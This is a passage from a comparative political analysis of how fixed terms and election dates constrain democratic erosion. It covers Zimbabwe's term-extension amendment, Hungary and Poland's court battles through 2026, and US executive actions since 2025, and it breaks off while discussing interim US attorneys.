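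Zimbabwe's constitutional amendment to extend Mnangagwa's term needed two-thirds of each house, and Zanu PF had won only 33 of the 80 Senate seats. Eighteen traditional leaders and two representatives of people with disabilities usually vote with the party, which brings it to 53 votes, one short of the 54 required. The bill passed the Senate by 75 to 4 because most opposition senators supported it. According to The Zimbabwean's *Senate passes constitutional amendments to extend Mnangagwa’s term* (2026), Sengezo Tshabangu took control of the main opposition party after the 2023 elections with help from Zanu PF and the courts. He recalled more than 20 of its legislators, Zanu PF won most of the by-elections that followed, and he gave other vacant seats to his own supporters. The government thus got its supermajority without waiting for a general election.

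Two other rules might have stopped the amendment. The constitution requires the government to publish the exact text of an amendment at least 90 days before it goes to parliament. *Man launches fresh Constitutional Court bid to nullify Mnangagwa term extension* (The Zimbabwean, 2026) reports a claim that parliament changed nine sections in ways missing from the published bill, including the section on the make-up of the Constitutional Court. Mbofana (2026), in *The Constitutional Court now needs to uphold and protect Zimbabwe’s supreme law*, points to section 328(7), under which an amendment that lets people stay longer in public office does not apply to those already in office. On that reading, Mnangagwa could lengthen his successors' terms but not his own. Opponents also say that the amendment needed a referendum. The government maintains that it followed the proper process.

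By late November 2026 the Constitutional Court had not settled the matter. In June it dismissed early challenges on procedural grounds. In November it delayed one hearing because some judges owed their appointments to the amendment they were supposed to review, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). It also heard three challenges that month without giving a judgment. On 25 November it postponed two more, one from an opposition party and one from veterans of the independence war, as The Zimbabwean's *Constitutional Court postpones MDC, war veterans’ CAB3 challenges* (2026) reports. The court still has time to restore the 2028 election.

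### Why some attempts fail

In the two blocked attempts, in Sri Lanka and Senegal, a court was willing to rule quickly against a sitting president. Sri Lanka's judges suspended the dissolution in four days and Senegal's annulled the postponement in twelve; in either case, a ruling a few months later would have been useless.

Who interpreted the constitution mattered more than its wording. Senegal's constitution bans changes to the length of a term, much as El Salvador's bans changes to the rules on presidential succession. Senegal's judges enforced the ban, but El Salvador's government had already replaced the judges who might have done the same.

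Courts like Senegal's seem to be rare. In the attempts Versteeg and colleagues examined, only Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped a president from evading a term limit. Niger's court tried and failed. Courts more often helped presidents, playing some part in 30 percent of successful evasions. Judges may find it easier to block a president who lacks the votes to change the rules, as in Sri Lanka, than one who has just changed them with a large majority.

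Divisions within ruling coalitions also stopped several attempts. Sri Lanka's crisis began when the governing coalition split, and without a majority Sirisena had no lawful way to bring the election forward. Grothe and Vaughan report that power brokers in Indonesia's ruling coalition kept President Joko Widodo from seeking a third term. Zanu PF, by contrast, did not split in parliament and also had the support of most opposition senators.

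Versteeg and colleagues found that in the great majority of failed amendments, the president gave up because of widespread popular resistance. Demonstrators in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. In Senegal, protests put pressure on Sall while the Council was deciding. But the effect of protest depends on how much force a government will use. In Burundi, security forces killed dozens of people who protested against President Pierre Nkurunziza's third term in 2015, and he stayed in office. In Zimbabwe, Human Rights Watch documented attacks on opponents of the amendment and arbitrary arrests, some around the public hearings on the bill, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term* (2026).

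These conditions tend to occur together, so a handful of cases cannot show which one matters most. A president who has not yet captured the courts usually also has less control over the party and the police. An election date or a term limit is therefore most likely to hold early in democratic erosion, and a leader who expects to reach one in five years has a reason to capture the courts before then.

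## Hungary and Poland compared: what a two-thirds majority changes

Hungary and Poland are similar enough to compare usefully. Both left communism in 1989 and 1990 and joined the European Union in 2004, and both had constitutional courts whose judges served nine-year terms. In each country a nationalist party came to power in the 2010s, set about taking control of the courts, and eventually lost an election to opponents who promised to repair the damage. The main difference is that in Hungary both the nationalist party and the party that replaced it won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution, while neither side did in Poland.

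### Hungary from 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won 263 of 386 seats, just over two-thirds, in April 2010 with about 53 percent of the vote. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution without a referendum or an intervening election. The constitution at the time required four-fifths of members to agree on the rules for drafting a new one, but two-thirds could repeal that requirement, and Fidesz did so within months.

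In its first year the government amended the old constitution twelve times. It also wrote a new one, the Fundamental Law, which took effect on 1 January 2012.

| Step | Start | Finish | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barring the Constitutional Court from reviewing most tax and budget laws | Court strikes down a tax, 26 October 2010 | Amendment passed, 16 November 2010 | 3 weeks |
| New constitution | Bill introduced, 14 March 2011 | Adopted, 18 April 2011 | 5 weeks |
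| Enlarging the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 | New constitution adopted, 18 April 2011 | New judges take their seats, 1 September 2011 | 4½ months |
| Removing the Supreme Court's president | Bill introduced, November 2011 | Term ends, 1 January 2012 | 6 weeks |
| Cutting judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 | New constitution adopted, 18 April 2011 | First judges leave, 30 June 2012 | 14 months |
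| Choosing a majority of the Constitutional Court | Government takes office, May 2010 | Eighth of 15 judges, April 2013 | 35 months |

The Constitutional Court took Fidesz the longest to control because the party let the sitting judges finish their terms and outvoted them by adding seats and filling vacancies. Fidesz could have removed them all by constitutional amendment, so their terms helped determine the pace only because it chose not to.

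Fidesz did not let András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, finish the six-year term to which Parliament had elected him in 2009. Baka had criticized the party's judicial reforms. The new constitution renamed the court the Kúria, and the government treated it as a new institution that needed a new president. Candidates had to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, and Baka's 17 years on the European Court of Human Rights did not count. That court later ruled that Hungary had violated his rights, but he did not get the post back. The new constitution also ended the data protection commissioner's term early, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law.

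The lower retirement age removed more than 200 judges, about a tenth of the judiciary. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in July 2012, shortly after the first of them had left. On 6 November the EU court ruled that Hungary had discriminated by age by lowering the limit abruptly and without a proper transition. Parliament responded in 2013 with a limit that would fall gradually to 65. The judges could return or take compensation, and most took compensation. Those who had run courts could reclaim their leadership posts only if those posts were vacant.

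In March 2013 Hungary's Parliament passed a fourth amendment to the new constitution. It allowed the Constitutional Court to review amendments only for whether Parliament had followed the right procedure, not for their content. Human Rights Watch's *Wrong Direction on Rights* found that the constitutional changes had effectively reversed earlier rulings of the court. The constitutional scholar Gábor Halmai, quoted in World Politics Review's *Hungary Moves to End Constitutional Oversight of the Majority*, said they meant the end of any constitutional check on the parliamentary majority. The same year, Fidesz abolished the age limit of 70 for constitutional judges. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) reports that this let five judges the party favored stay on.

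### Poland from 2015

Law and Justice won 235 of 460 seats in the Sejm, Poland's lower house, in October 2015. It also controlled the Senate, and its ally Andrzej Duda was president. But a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in the Sejm, or 307 if every member votes.

Law and Justice started with the Constitutional Tribunal, whose 15 judges the Sejm elects for single nine-year terms. The outgoing Sejm had just elected five judges, three for seats that fell vacant before the new Sejm met and two for seats that would fall vacant in December. Duda refused to swear in any of them. On 2 December the new Sejm elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore in four that night. The next day the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had been entitled to fill the three earlier seats but not the other two, so Law and Justice had a lawful claim to only two of the five seats it had taken.

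The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, would not assign cases to the three judges whose seats already belonged to someone else. In the following months, Parliament passed two laws that would have hampered the Tribunal's work. The Tribunal struck down both, but the government refused to publish the rulings. Rzepliński stayed in office until his term ended on 19 December 2016. By then Parliament had created the post of acting president. Duda appointed Julia Przyłębska to it on 20 December and made her president the next day. She immediately admitted the three judges to the bench.

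This was one of the most clearly binding dates in either country. The government had its judges, its candidate and its law ready, and it acted within a day. The date delayed the government's control of the Tribunal by about a year, but it slowed other legislation much less, because the government was already ignoring rulings it disliked.

If Law and Justice had filled only the seats it was legally entitled to fill, it would have had five of the court's 15 by mid-2017 and a majority in December 2019, two months after the next parliamentary election. Instead, at the end of 2016 it had seven seats, including the three disputed ones, and a court president who could decide which judges heard which cases.

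The Tribunal then made other terms easier to end. In June 2017 it ruled against the procedure for choosing the judges who sit on the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates candidates for judicial posts, and against giving those judges individual terms. This gave Parliament a legal argument for replacing all 15 judges on the council in March 2018, although the constitution sets its members' terms at four years. A friendly constitutional court could thus give Law and Justice some of the power that Fidesz had gained from its two-thirds majority.

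The government had more difficulty with the Supreme Court. In July 2017 Parliament passed a bill to retire all its judges except those the justice minister wanted to keep, but President Duda vetoed it after large protests. A new version, in force from April 2018, lowered the retirement age from 70 to 65. It covered 27 of the 72 sitting judges, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose six-year constitutional term ran until April 2020. Gersdorf refused to recognize the law and kept coming to work.

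On 19 October 2018, three and a half months after the law took effect for these judges, the EU court ordered Poland to suspend it while the case was pending. Poland also had to let the judges return to their old positions and could not appoint a replacement for Gersdorf. Parliament reversed the law in November, and Gersdorf served out her term. In June 2019 the court ruled that Poland had violated the independence of judges.

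Speed alone does not explain why Poland's judges returned and most of Hungary's did not, because the Hungarian ruling in 2012 also came roughly four months after the first judges left. By then, many of the leadership posts in Hungary had been filled, whereas the Polish order kept the seats open. It also helped that Poland had only 27 judges to return, and that Gersdorf's term was set by a constitution the government could not amend.

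Law and Justice won again in 2019 but lost its majority in the regularly scheduled election of October 2023, when turnout reached a record 74 percent. Donald Tusk's coalition took office that December with 248 seats.

### Poland after 2023

The same fixed terms then constrained Tusk. Duda was president until August 2025, and overriding a presidential veto takes three-fifths of the votes in the Sejm, or 276 if all members vote. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that would have let judges once again choose their own representatives on the National Council of the Judiciary. Duda sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal, where Law and Justice's appointees sat, some with terms running past 2030.

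The coalition was still in office when Duda's term ended in 2025, but Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, narrowly won the election to succeed him. Nawrocki's term runs until August 2030, nearly three years past the next parliamentary election. With two-thirds of the Sejm, the coalition could have avoided much of this constraint by amending the constitution, since a Polish president cannot veto an amendment.

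Where it lacked the votes, Tusk's government also looked for ways around the rules. Within a week of taking office, it used the state's powers as a shareholder to replace the heads of public television and radio. In January 2024 it removed the national prosecutor, whose dismissal required the president's consent, by declaring that his appointment had never been valid. Its supporters saw these moves as correcting earlier illegal acts, but the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw, which had criticized the old public broadcaster, questioned the legal basis for the media takeover.

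### Hungary in 2026

According to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026), Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of 199 seats on 12 April 2026. That was eight more than it needed to amend the constitution. Parliament elected Magyar prime minister on 9 May.

Fidesz had left loyalists in posts with long terms and greatly expanded the use of cardinal laws, which only a two-thirds majority can change. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, counts about 35 areas that the constitution reserved for such laws, among them family policy and taxation. A government with an ordinary majority would have been in much the same position as Tusk's.

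In March, Magyar promised to remove officials he called Fidesz's "puppets", including President Tamás Sulyok, whose five-year term was due to run until 4 March 2029. After the election, he gave Sulyok and others until 31 May to resign. They refused, and the government published a draft constitutional amendment on 22 June. ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports that parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session.

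Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July. He thought it violated constitutional principles, but according to Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026), he saw no lawful way to challenge its content. The restriction that Fidesz had placed on the Constitutional Court in 2013 left Sulyok, a Fidesz appointee, without a remedy. His term ended on 20 July, 99 days after the election and more than two and a half years early.

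Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026) reports that Parliament elected Baka president on 11 August. He is the judge whom Orbán removed from the Supreme Court in 2011.

The amendment also restored the age limit of 70 for constitutional judges. This ended the terms of four of the 15 judges on 1 September, including the court's president, Péter Polt, a former chief prosecutor and longtime ally of Orbán. Fidesz counts five removals. Parliament had already elected one new judge on 27 July, in a process critics compared to Orbán's methods, according to HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026). It elected five more on 15 September, about four months after Magyar took office. The new majority had then chosen six of the 15 judges, two short of a majority on the court. Fidesz had needed more than a year to fill as many seats.

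### Restoring the rule of law by ending terms

Both sides in the argument over Sulyok's removal accept that Fidesz damaged the rule of law, but they disagree about whether a new majority may end a fixed term early to repair it.

Nóra Chronowski, a constitutional lawyer, defends President Sulyok's removal as an exceptional and temporary measure in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). She argues that Sulyok had lost credibility as a neutral guardian of the constitution. In April 2025 he signed, without public objection, an amendment that let ministers suspend some dual citizens' Hungarian citizenship and gave the government a basis for banning Budapest Pride. He turned to the Constitutional Court and the Venice Commission only when his own job was at risk. She also says the amendment did not single him out unfairly, because Parliament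 remained free to elect him again. This is her weakest argument, since the party that had just removed him controlled the vote. In September Parliament elected Chronowski to the Constitutional Court on Tisza's nomination, according to ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait*.

Impeachment is the ordinary way to remove a president, but the Constitutional Court makes the final decision, and in June all its judges were still Fidesz-era appointees. Magyar could also cite a pre-election promise and polls in which about 70 percent of respondents supported the removal.

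The government also faced deadlines. The president may dissolve Parliament if it does not adopt a budget by the end of March, and Fidesz's appointees on the Budget Council could veto the budget, so together they could have forced an early election. The amendment removed President Sulyok and abolished the council's veto, though abolishing the veto alone would have been enough to prevent this. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, adds that some of the EU money frozen under Orbán was about to expire, which gave the government another reason to hurry.

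Critics objected first to the haste. The public had five days to comment on the draft, although the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, points out that the law requires at least eight. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, its lawyers Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) accept that Sulyok's conduct could justify his removal, but they fault the government for giving almost no reasons and for not explaining why it had rejected the alternatives. Amnesty International's Hungarian branch considered him unfit for office but wanted him removed by impeachment, according to IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok*.

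The more lasting worry is that if a one-sentence amendment can end a president's term, the next party with a two-thirds majority can use another to remove a chief prosecutor or an auditor. Magyar replied that the amendment dealt with a single untenable situation and gave later majorities no general power to dismiss officials. But a later majority that can pass its own amendment does not need such a power.

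The age limit raises a similar problem. Restoring a limit that had existed until 2013 is easier to defend than inventing one, but the restored limit also removed sitting judges, and Human Rights Watch compared it to the lower retirement age that Fidesz had used to force out senior judges. Fazekas and colleagues argue that age was the wrong criterion. They would have removed every judge whom Fidesz had chosen without the opposition's participation. This would have removed more judges, but under an objective rule based on how they were selected.

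Parts of the amendment limit the new government. Constitutional judges can again elect their own president and review tax and budget laws. Another provision looks more partisan. It bars anyone who has served 12 years in Parliament from standing again, and Gizińska notes that this rules out 22 of Fidesz's 52 members at the next election. Tisza is a new party, so few of its members have served that long.

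The Venice Commission has not yet given the opinion that Sulyok requested in June. It first planned to consider the request urgently, then in October. Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, reports that the commission will now take up the opinion at its session on 11 and 12 December, together with the government's questions about a new constitution. By then Sulyok will have been out of office for almost five months.

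#### The official who stayed

András Varga, a prominent Fidesz appointee, was still president of the Kúria in early December 2026. He had taken office in 2021 for a nine-year term, over the objections of the judges' own council. Fazekas and colleagues say that he had no meaningful experience as an ordinary judge and that his election relied on tailor-made legislation.

Tisza could have ended his term the same way as Sulyok's, but the amendment instead let judges start proceedings to remove him and left the details to later legislation. Fazekas and colleagues warned in August that this could split the judiciary and leave in office a president whom most judges wanted gone.

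The conflict has since become public. On 2 December six members of the National Judicial Council, a body elected by judges, asked President Baka to consider starting Varga's removal (Haász 2026, *Bírók kérik az államfőt, hogy vizsgálja meg Varga Zs. András kúriai elnök*). They objected to the way he had appointed judges and court leaders. Varga called an extraordinary meeting of the Kúria (Kozics 2026, *Rendkívüli ülést hívott össze a Kúria elnöke*). Magyar has called him Orbán's janissary, and Varga declined to comment (Haász 2026, *Már tanácselnökké kinevezése másnapján lemondott Varga Zs. András egyik bizalmasa a Kúrián*). The fixed term was not what kept Varga in office that long, because the government had the votes to end it and chose another method.

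### How much the votes explain

In the cases below, officials usually served out their terms when the government could not amend the constitution.

| Official | Did the government have two-thirds? | Term due to end | Left office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| András Baka, Supreme Court president, Hungary | Yes | June 2015 | January 2012 |
| András Jóri, data protection commissioner, Hungary | Yes | September 2014 | January 2012 |
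| Andrzej Rzepliński, Constitutional Tribunal president, Poland | No | December 2016 | December 2016 |
| Jan Grzęda, National Council of the Judiciary, Poland | No | January 2020 | March 2018 |
| Małgorzata Gersdorf, Supreme Court president, Poland | No | April 2020 | April 2020 |
| Andrzej Duda, president, Poland | No | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Tamás Sulyok, president, Hungary | Yes | March 2029 | July 2026 |

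These are prominent cases rather than a representative sample, and Grzęda's case shows that a simple majority can sometimes end a term too. Gersdorf might also have lost her post without the EU court. The safest conclusion is that fixed terms lasted longest where governments lacked the votes to change them, and that even there someone had to enforce them.

Tsveta Petrova compared the two governments and found that a two-thirds majority did not make erosion faster overall. Law and Justice moved quickly partly by breaking rules that Fidesz could rewrite with its two-thirds majority. This left Law and Justice's changes open to challenge, and Polish courts and the EU Court of Justice challenged them repeatedly. Fidesz's changes were usually legal in Hungary by the time anyone could bring a case.

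Much else differed between the countries. Poles elect their president directly, which can give the president a mandate that rivals the government's, while in Hungary parliament chooses the president. In 2010 Hungary's main left-wing party was discredited and the country was recovering from a financial crisis, whereas Law and Justice in Poland faced a stronger opposition and large independent broadcasters. The EU had also become more willing to act by the time it challenged Poland. Its 2012 case against Hungary rested on age discrimination because EU institutions did not yet have a way to defend judicial independence directly. By 2018 the EU court had ruled that member states must guarantee judicial independence, and the case against Poland relied on that principle.

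A comparison within Hungary avoids most of these differences. Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in a by-election in February 2015, but Orbán remained in charge and the party still had a comfortable majority. In November 2016 the government tried to amend the constitution to prevent the EU from resettling migrants in Hungary. The amendment received 131 votes, two short of the 133 it needed. After Fidesz regained two-thirds in the April 2018 election, Parliament adopted a similar ban in June. The missing votes had delayed it by 19 months. The government, its leader and its wishes had hardly changed between the two attempts, though this was only one amendment, and it concerned migration rather than an attack on a court.

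Hungary's electoral system also makes two-thirds majorities unusually easy to win. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, notes that Tisza turned 54 percent of the vote into about 70 percent of the seats, and that Fidesz won almost 68 percent of the seats with the same vote share in 2022. Poland's more proportional system has never given one party two-thirds. In Hungary, a rule meant to require broad agreement has let a party with little more than half the vote rewrite the calendar alone. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have needed another party's votes to remove Sulyok before 2029.

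## The United States since 2025: fast executive action within fixed terms

American democracy has declined faster since Donald Trump began his second term on 20 January 2025 than Hungary's or Poland's did. If fixed calendars limited the speed of erosion, he should have had to move slowly. The president cannot move an election, federal judges serve for life, and members of many agencies serve long staggered terms. Neither party has close to the votes needed to amend the Constitution, which takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

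### A large fall in one year

The US score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24 percent in 2025, from 0.75 to 0.57, and the country dropped from 20th place to 51st out of 179. Nord and colleagues call this the largest one-year fall in American history. In the four years of Trump's first term, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

The fall of 0.22 includes 0.04 from 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. Nord and colleagues attribute that part to events such as Trump's campaign threats against broadcasters. V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, attributes the whole fall to a single year when he compares Trump with Viktor Orbán in an interview quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026).

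| Part of the index | Score in 2023 or 2024 | Score in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberties | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The component scores fit the fixed-date explanation better than the total score does. The score for Congress fell most, and the Republicans who controlled Congress could stop checking the president on any day they chose. The score for the courts fell much less, and a president has to wait for judges to leave before replacing them. The scores for elections could not fall, because 2025 was not an election year. A gradual tightening of experts' standards could not produce a drop this steep in one year, though a year of alarming news might have made many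 experts harsher at once.

Carrier and Carothers (2025), in *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, compared the United States with seven other countries where elected leaders had weakened democracy. They found that seven months into his second term, Trump had moved faster than the other leaders but had done less severe damage. This is compatible with V-Dem's scores, since the United States started from a high score and Hungary's score under Orbán kept falling for years after the first 0.22 points. V-Dem still classes the United States as an electoral democracy.

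Carrier and Carothers also found that leaders elsewhere mostly changed statutes, while Trump relied on executive orders, emergency powers and funding cuts. An executive order needs only the president's signature, whereas a statute must pass two chambers. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, more than in his entire first term. Congress passed 49 laws that year, almost all on minor matters. A bill he badly wanted, which would require documentary proof of citizenship to register to vote, passed the House in April 2025 but did not reach Senate debate until March 2026.

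### Restoring presidential control

The administration describes much of this as taking back control of the executive branch. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the legal argument that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president. On this view, officials who enforce the law exercise that power, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will, and a statute that says otherwise is invalid. Smith's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a defense of this view in a conservative outlet, stresses that it applies to any president. Chief Justice John Roberts, quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*, defends it on democratic grounds, arguing that voters can hold the president responsible for officials only if the president can remove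 them.

This argument is serious when applied to regulatory agencies, because voters cannot dismiss a trade commissioner and replacing officials after an election is not erosion in itself. But it doesn't cover Trump's orders against law firms that had represented his political opponents, which four federal judges found unconstitutional, or his withholding of money that Congress had told the government to spend, since law firms are outside the executive branch and Congress has the power to decide on spending.

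### Steps with no date in the way

On his first day Trump signed 26 executive orders and pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Within weeks the government had ended more than 90 percent of the contracts of USAID, the foreign aid agency. The Department of Government Efficiency, a temporary office first led by Elon Musk, pushed through mass layoffs and voluntary departures. By the end of the year more than 300,000 employees had left the federal government.

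A few of these early steps did face a short waiting period. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, an official who audits an agency from within. Trump dismissed inspectors general at about 17 agencies on his fifth day without giving notice. In September 2025 a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. The notice requirement gives inspectors general little protection if courts won't reinstate those dismissed without it.

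The Trump administration also used the end of the budget year against Congress. Under a 1974 law, a president who asks Congress to cancel spending may freeze the money for 45 days while Congress decides. In late August 2025 Trump asked to cancel 4.9 billion dollars of foreign aid. The money would expire with the budget year on 30 September, before the 45 days ended, so Congress could not defeat the request by doing nothing. On 26 September the Supreme Court let the administration keep most of the money frozen.

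### Preparation before 2025

Much of the work for these first weeks was finished before Trump took office. In April 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published Project 2025, a plan of about 900 pages for the next Republican administration. Heritage also built a database of potential staff and ran training courses for them. Trump disowned the project during the campaign, but Russell Vought, who wrote its chapter on the Executive Office of the President, became his budget director. According to a tracker cited by Nord and colleagues, about 52 percent of the project's 320 objectives had been achieved by early 2026.

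That figure does not show how much the plan sped things up, because any Republican president might have pursued many of the same aims. It is better to compare Trump's two terms. In 2017 he had the same constitution, the same powers to issue orders and pardons, and a Congress his party controlled. He signed 55 executive orders that year, about a quarter as many as in 2025, and V-Dem's index fell by an average of 0.03 a year over his first term, compared with 0.18 in 2025. The calendar was the same both times, so it can't account for the difference.

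Preparation is one possible explanation for the speed. By 2025 Trump also had a more loyal party, a Supreme Court with three of his own appointees and four years' experience of the job. Some of the fastest steps, such as the pardons, needed little preparation, and others did not get the preparation they needed. The efficiency office improvised a good deal, and in February 2025 the government dismissed several hundred people who help look after its nuclear weapons, then called most of them back within days.

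The clearest sign of preparation is an order to strip job protections from civil servants who influence policy. Trump first signed it in October 2020, Biden revoked it three months later, and Trump reinstated it on his first day back in office in 2025. Having the text ready saved drafting time but very little of the year that followed, because the order could not take full effect until the personnel office had proposed a rule, read tens of thousands of public comments and published a final version in February 2026.

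### Agency members with staggered terms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, has five members with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, their dismissal letters said that keeping them on would not fit his administration's priorities.

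Slaughter's term ran until September 2029, so the dismissal came four and a half years early. But the Democratic chair had already left, leaving each party with two seats, and the Senate confirmed a third Republican in April. The dismissals therefore gave Trump's party a majority on the commission only about three weeks sooner. The staggered terms had mainly protected the presence of a minority, whose members can read internal documents and publish dissents.

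Trump did the same at other agencies. The Congressional Research Service counts dozens of dismissed officials whose terms the law protected. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) mentions agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products. At the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between unions and employers, the dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025 left two members. The board needs three to decide a case, so the dismissal immediately stopped its rulings. A president who wanted new rulings from the board had to wait eleven months, until the Senate confirmed new members in December.

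Members of at least eight agencies sued. Lower courts ordered the government to reinstate Wilcox and Slaughter, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling in which the Supreme Court upheld the same protection that covered Slaughter. The Supreme Court suspended those orders while the cases continued, so apart from brief returns, both women were out of office long before any final decision.

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues in the government's name. The Court limited its decision to the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. Their statutory terms still set the latest date by which they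 must leave or be reappointed, but no longer protect them from earlier removal.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor disputes the majority's history. She argues that the Constitution has no clause on removing officials and that the founding generation disagreed about removal. She also asks what will happen to civil servants and to specialist courts within the executive branch, since by the majority's reasoning they too exercise some executive power.

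This was a bypass by reinterpretation, like the Salvadoran ruling on re-election, but nobody replaced judges to obtain it, and the Court had been narrowing *Humphrey's Executor* since 2010. It did depend on earlier waits for seats to open. Three of the six justices in the majority filled vacancies that arose between 2016 and 2020, before or during Trump's first term, which is part of the reason steps that took days in 2025 held up in court.

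### The Federal Reserve

Trump got a different result when he tried to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. By the formula for staggered courts, a president with no allies on the board could wait up to eight years, or two full terms, for a majority. Even a board majority would not control interest rates, because a committee of the seven governors and five regional reserve bank presidents sets them. A White House that relied on governors alone would need all seven for a majority of that committee.

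In August 2025 Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until January 2038. He accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence in 2021 mortgage applications. Her lawyers call it an inadvertent error and say that she described one of the homes as a vacation home in other documents. Prosecutors have not charged her. Rugaber (2026), in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, reports that no president had previously tried to remove a governor in the bank's 113 years.

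In Cook's case, the courts kept the official in place during the lawsuit. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* reports that a district judge blocked her dismissal and an appeals court left the block in place. On the day it decided Slaughter's case, the Supreme Court also ruled that Cook could stay while her lawsuit continues. The Court had hinted at an exception for the Federal Reserve more than a year earlier, in an order that let other dismissals go ahead. That order, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*, called the Federal Reserve "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity".

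That ruling is narrow. Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the government lost because it had not let Cook answer the accusation. The justices upheld the rule that a governor can be dismissed only for cause, but did not decide whether the mortgage forms amount to cause. They suggested in a footnote that Trump could try again after giving Cook proper notice and a chance to respond.

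He did so in October 2026, when he appointed a three-member committee to hold a hearing at the White House early the next month. Its members are his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. Cook's lawyers first asked for a date after the Federal Reserve's December meeting, then refused to take part. They call the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The White House has said the hearing may go ahead without her in December. In mid-November, 15 months after the first attempt to remove her, Cook was still a governor.

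Trump did wait for the most important seat, the Federal Reserve chair. He had wanted Jerome Powell out of it for years, but Powell's term as chairman lasted until May 2026. The Justice Department investigated Powell's testimony about a building renovation, but Rugaber (2026) reports in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* that a judge threw out the department's subpoenas and it later dropped the case. Trump had named Kevin Warsh as his choice to succeed Powell in January, about four months before the post was due to open. Choosing a successor that early is good evidence that the date was binding. In September 2026, the Fed under Warsh raised interest rates, although Trump had demanded a cut.

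| Official | Term due to end | Trump's move | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gwynne Wilcox, National Labor Relations Board | August 2028 | Dismissed January 2025 | Out of office |
| Alvaro Bedoya, FTC | September 2026 | Dismissed March 2025 | Out of office |
| Rebecca Slaughter, FTC | September 2029 | Dismissed March 2025 | Out of office |
| Jerome Powell, Federal Reserve chairman | May 2026 | Pressure and an investigation | Served out the term |
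| Lisa Cook, Federal Reserve governor | January 2038 | Dismissal attempted August 2025 | In office in mid-November 2026 |

All five had fixed statutory terms, so term length cannot explain why three lost their posts and two did not. The courts treated the Federal Reserve as special. Financial markets may also have helped, since a president who seizes control of interest rates risks an immediate rise in borrowing costs, while dismissing a labor official carries no such risk.

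### Interim US attorneys

US attorneys are the chief federal prosecutors in their districts, and the Senate has to confirm them. When a post is empty, the attorney general may fill it for 120 days. After that, the district's judges may choose someone to serve until the Senate confirms a nominee. The 120-day limit is meant to push the president to seek Senate confirmation by ending an appointment the government has already made, whereas a judge's term keeps the government from making one until the term ends.

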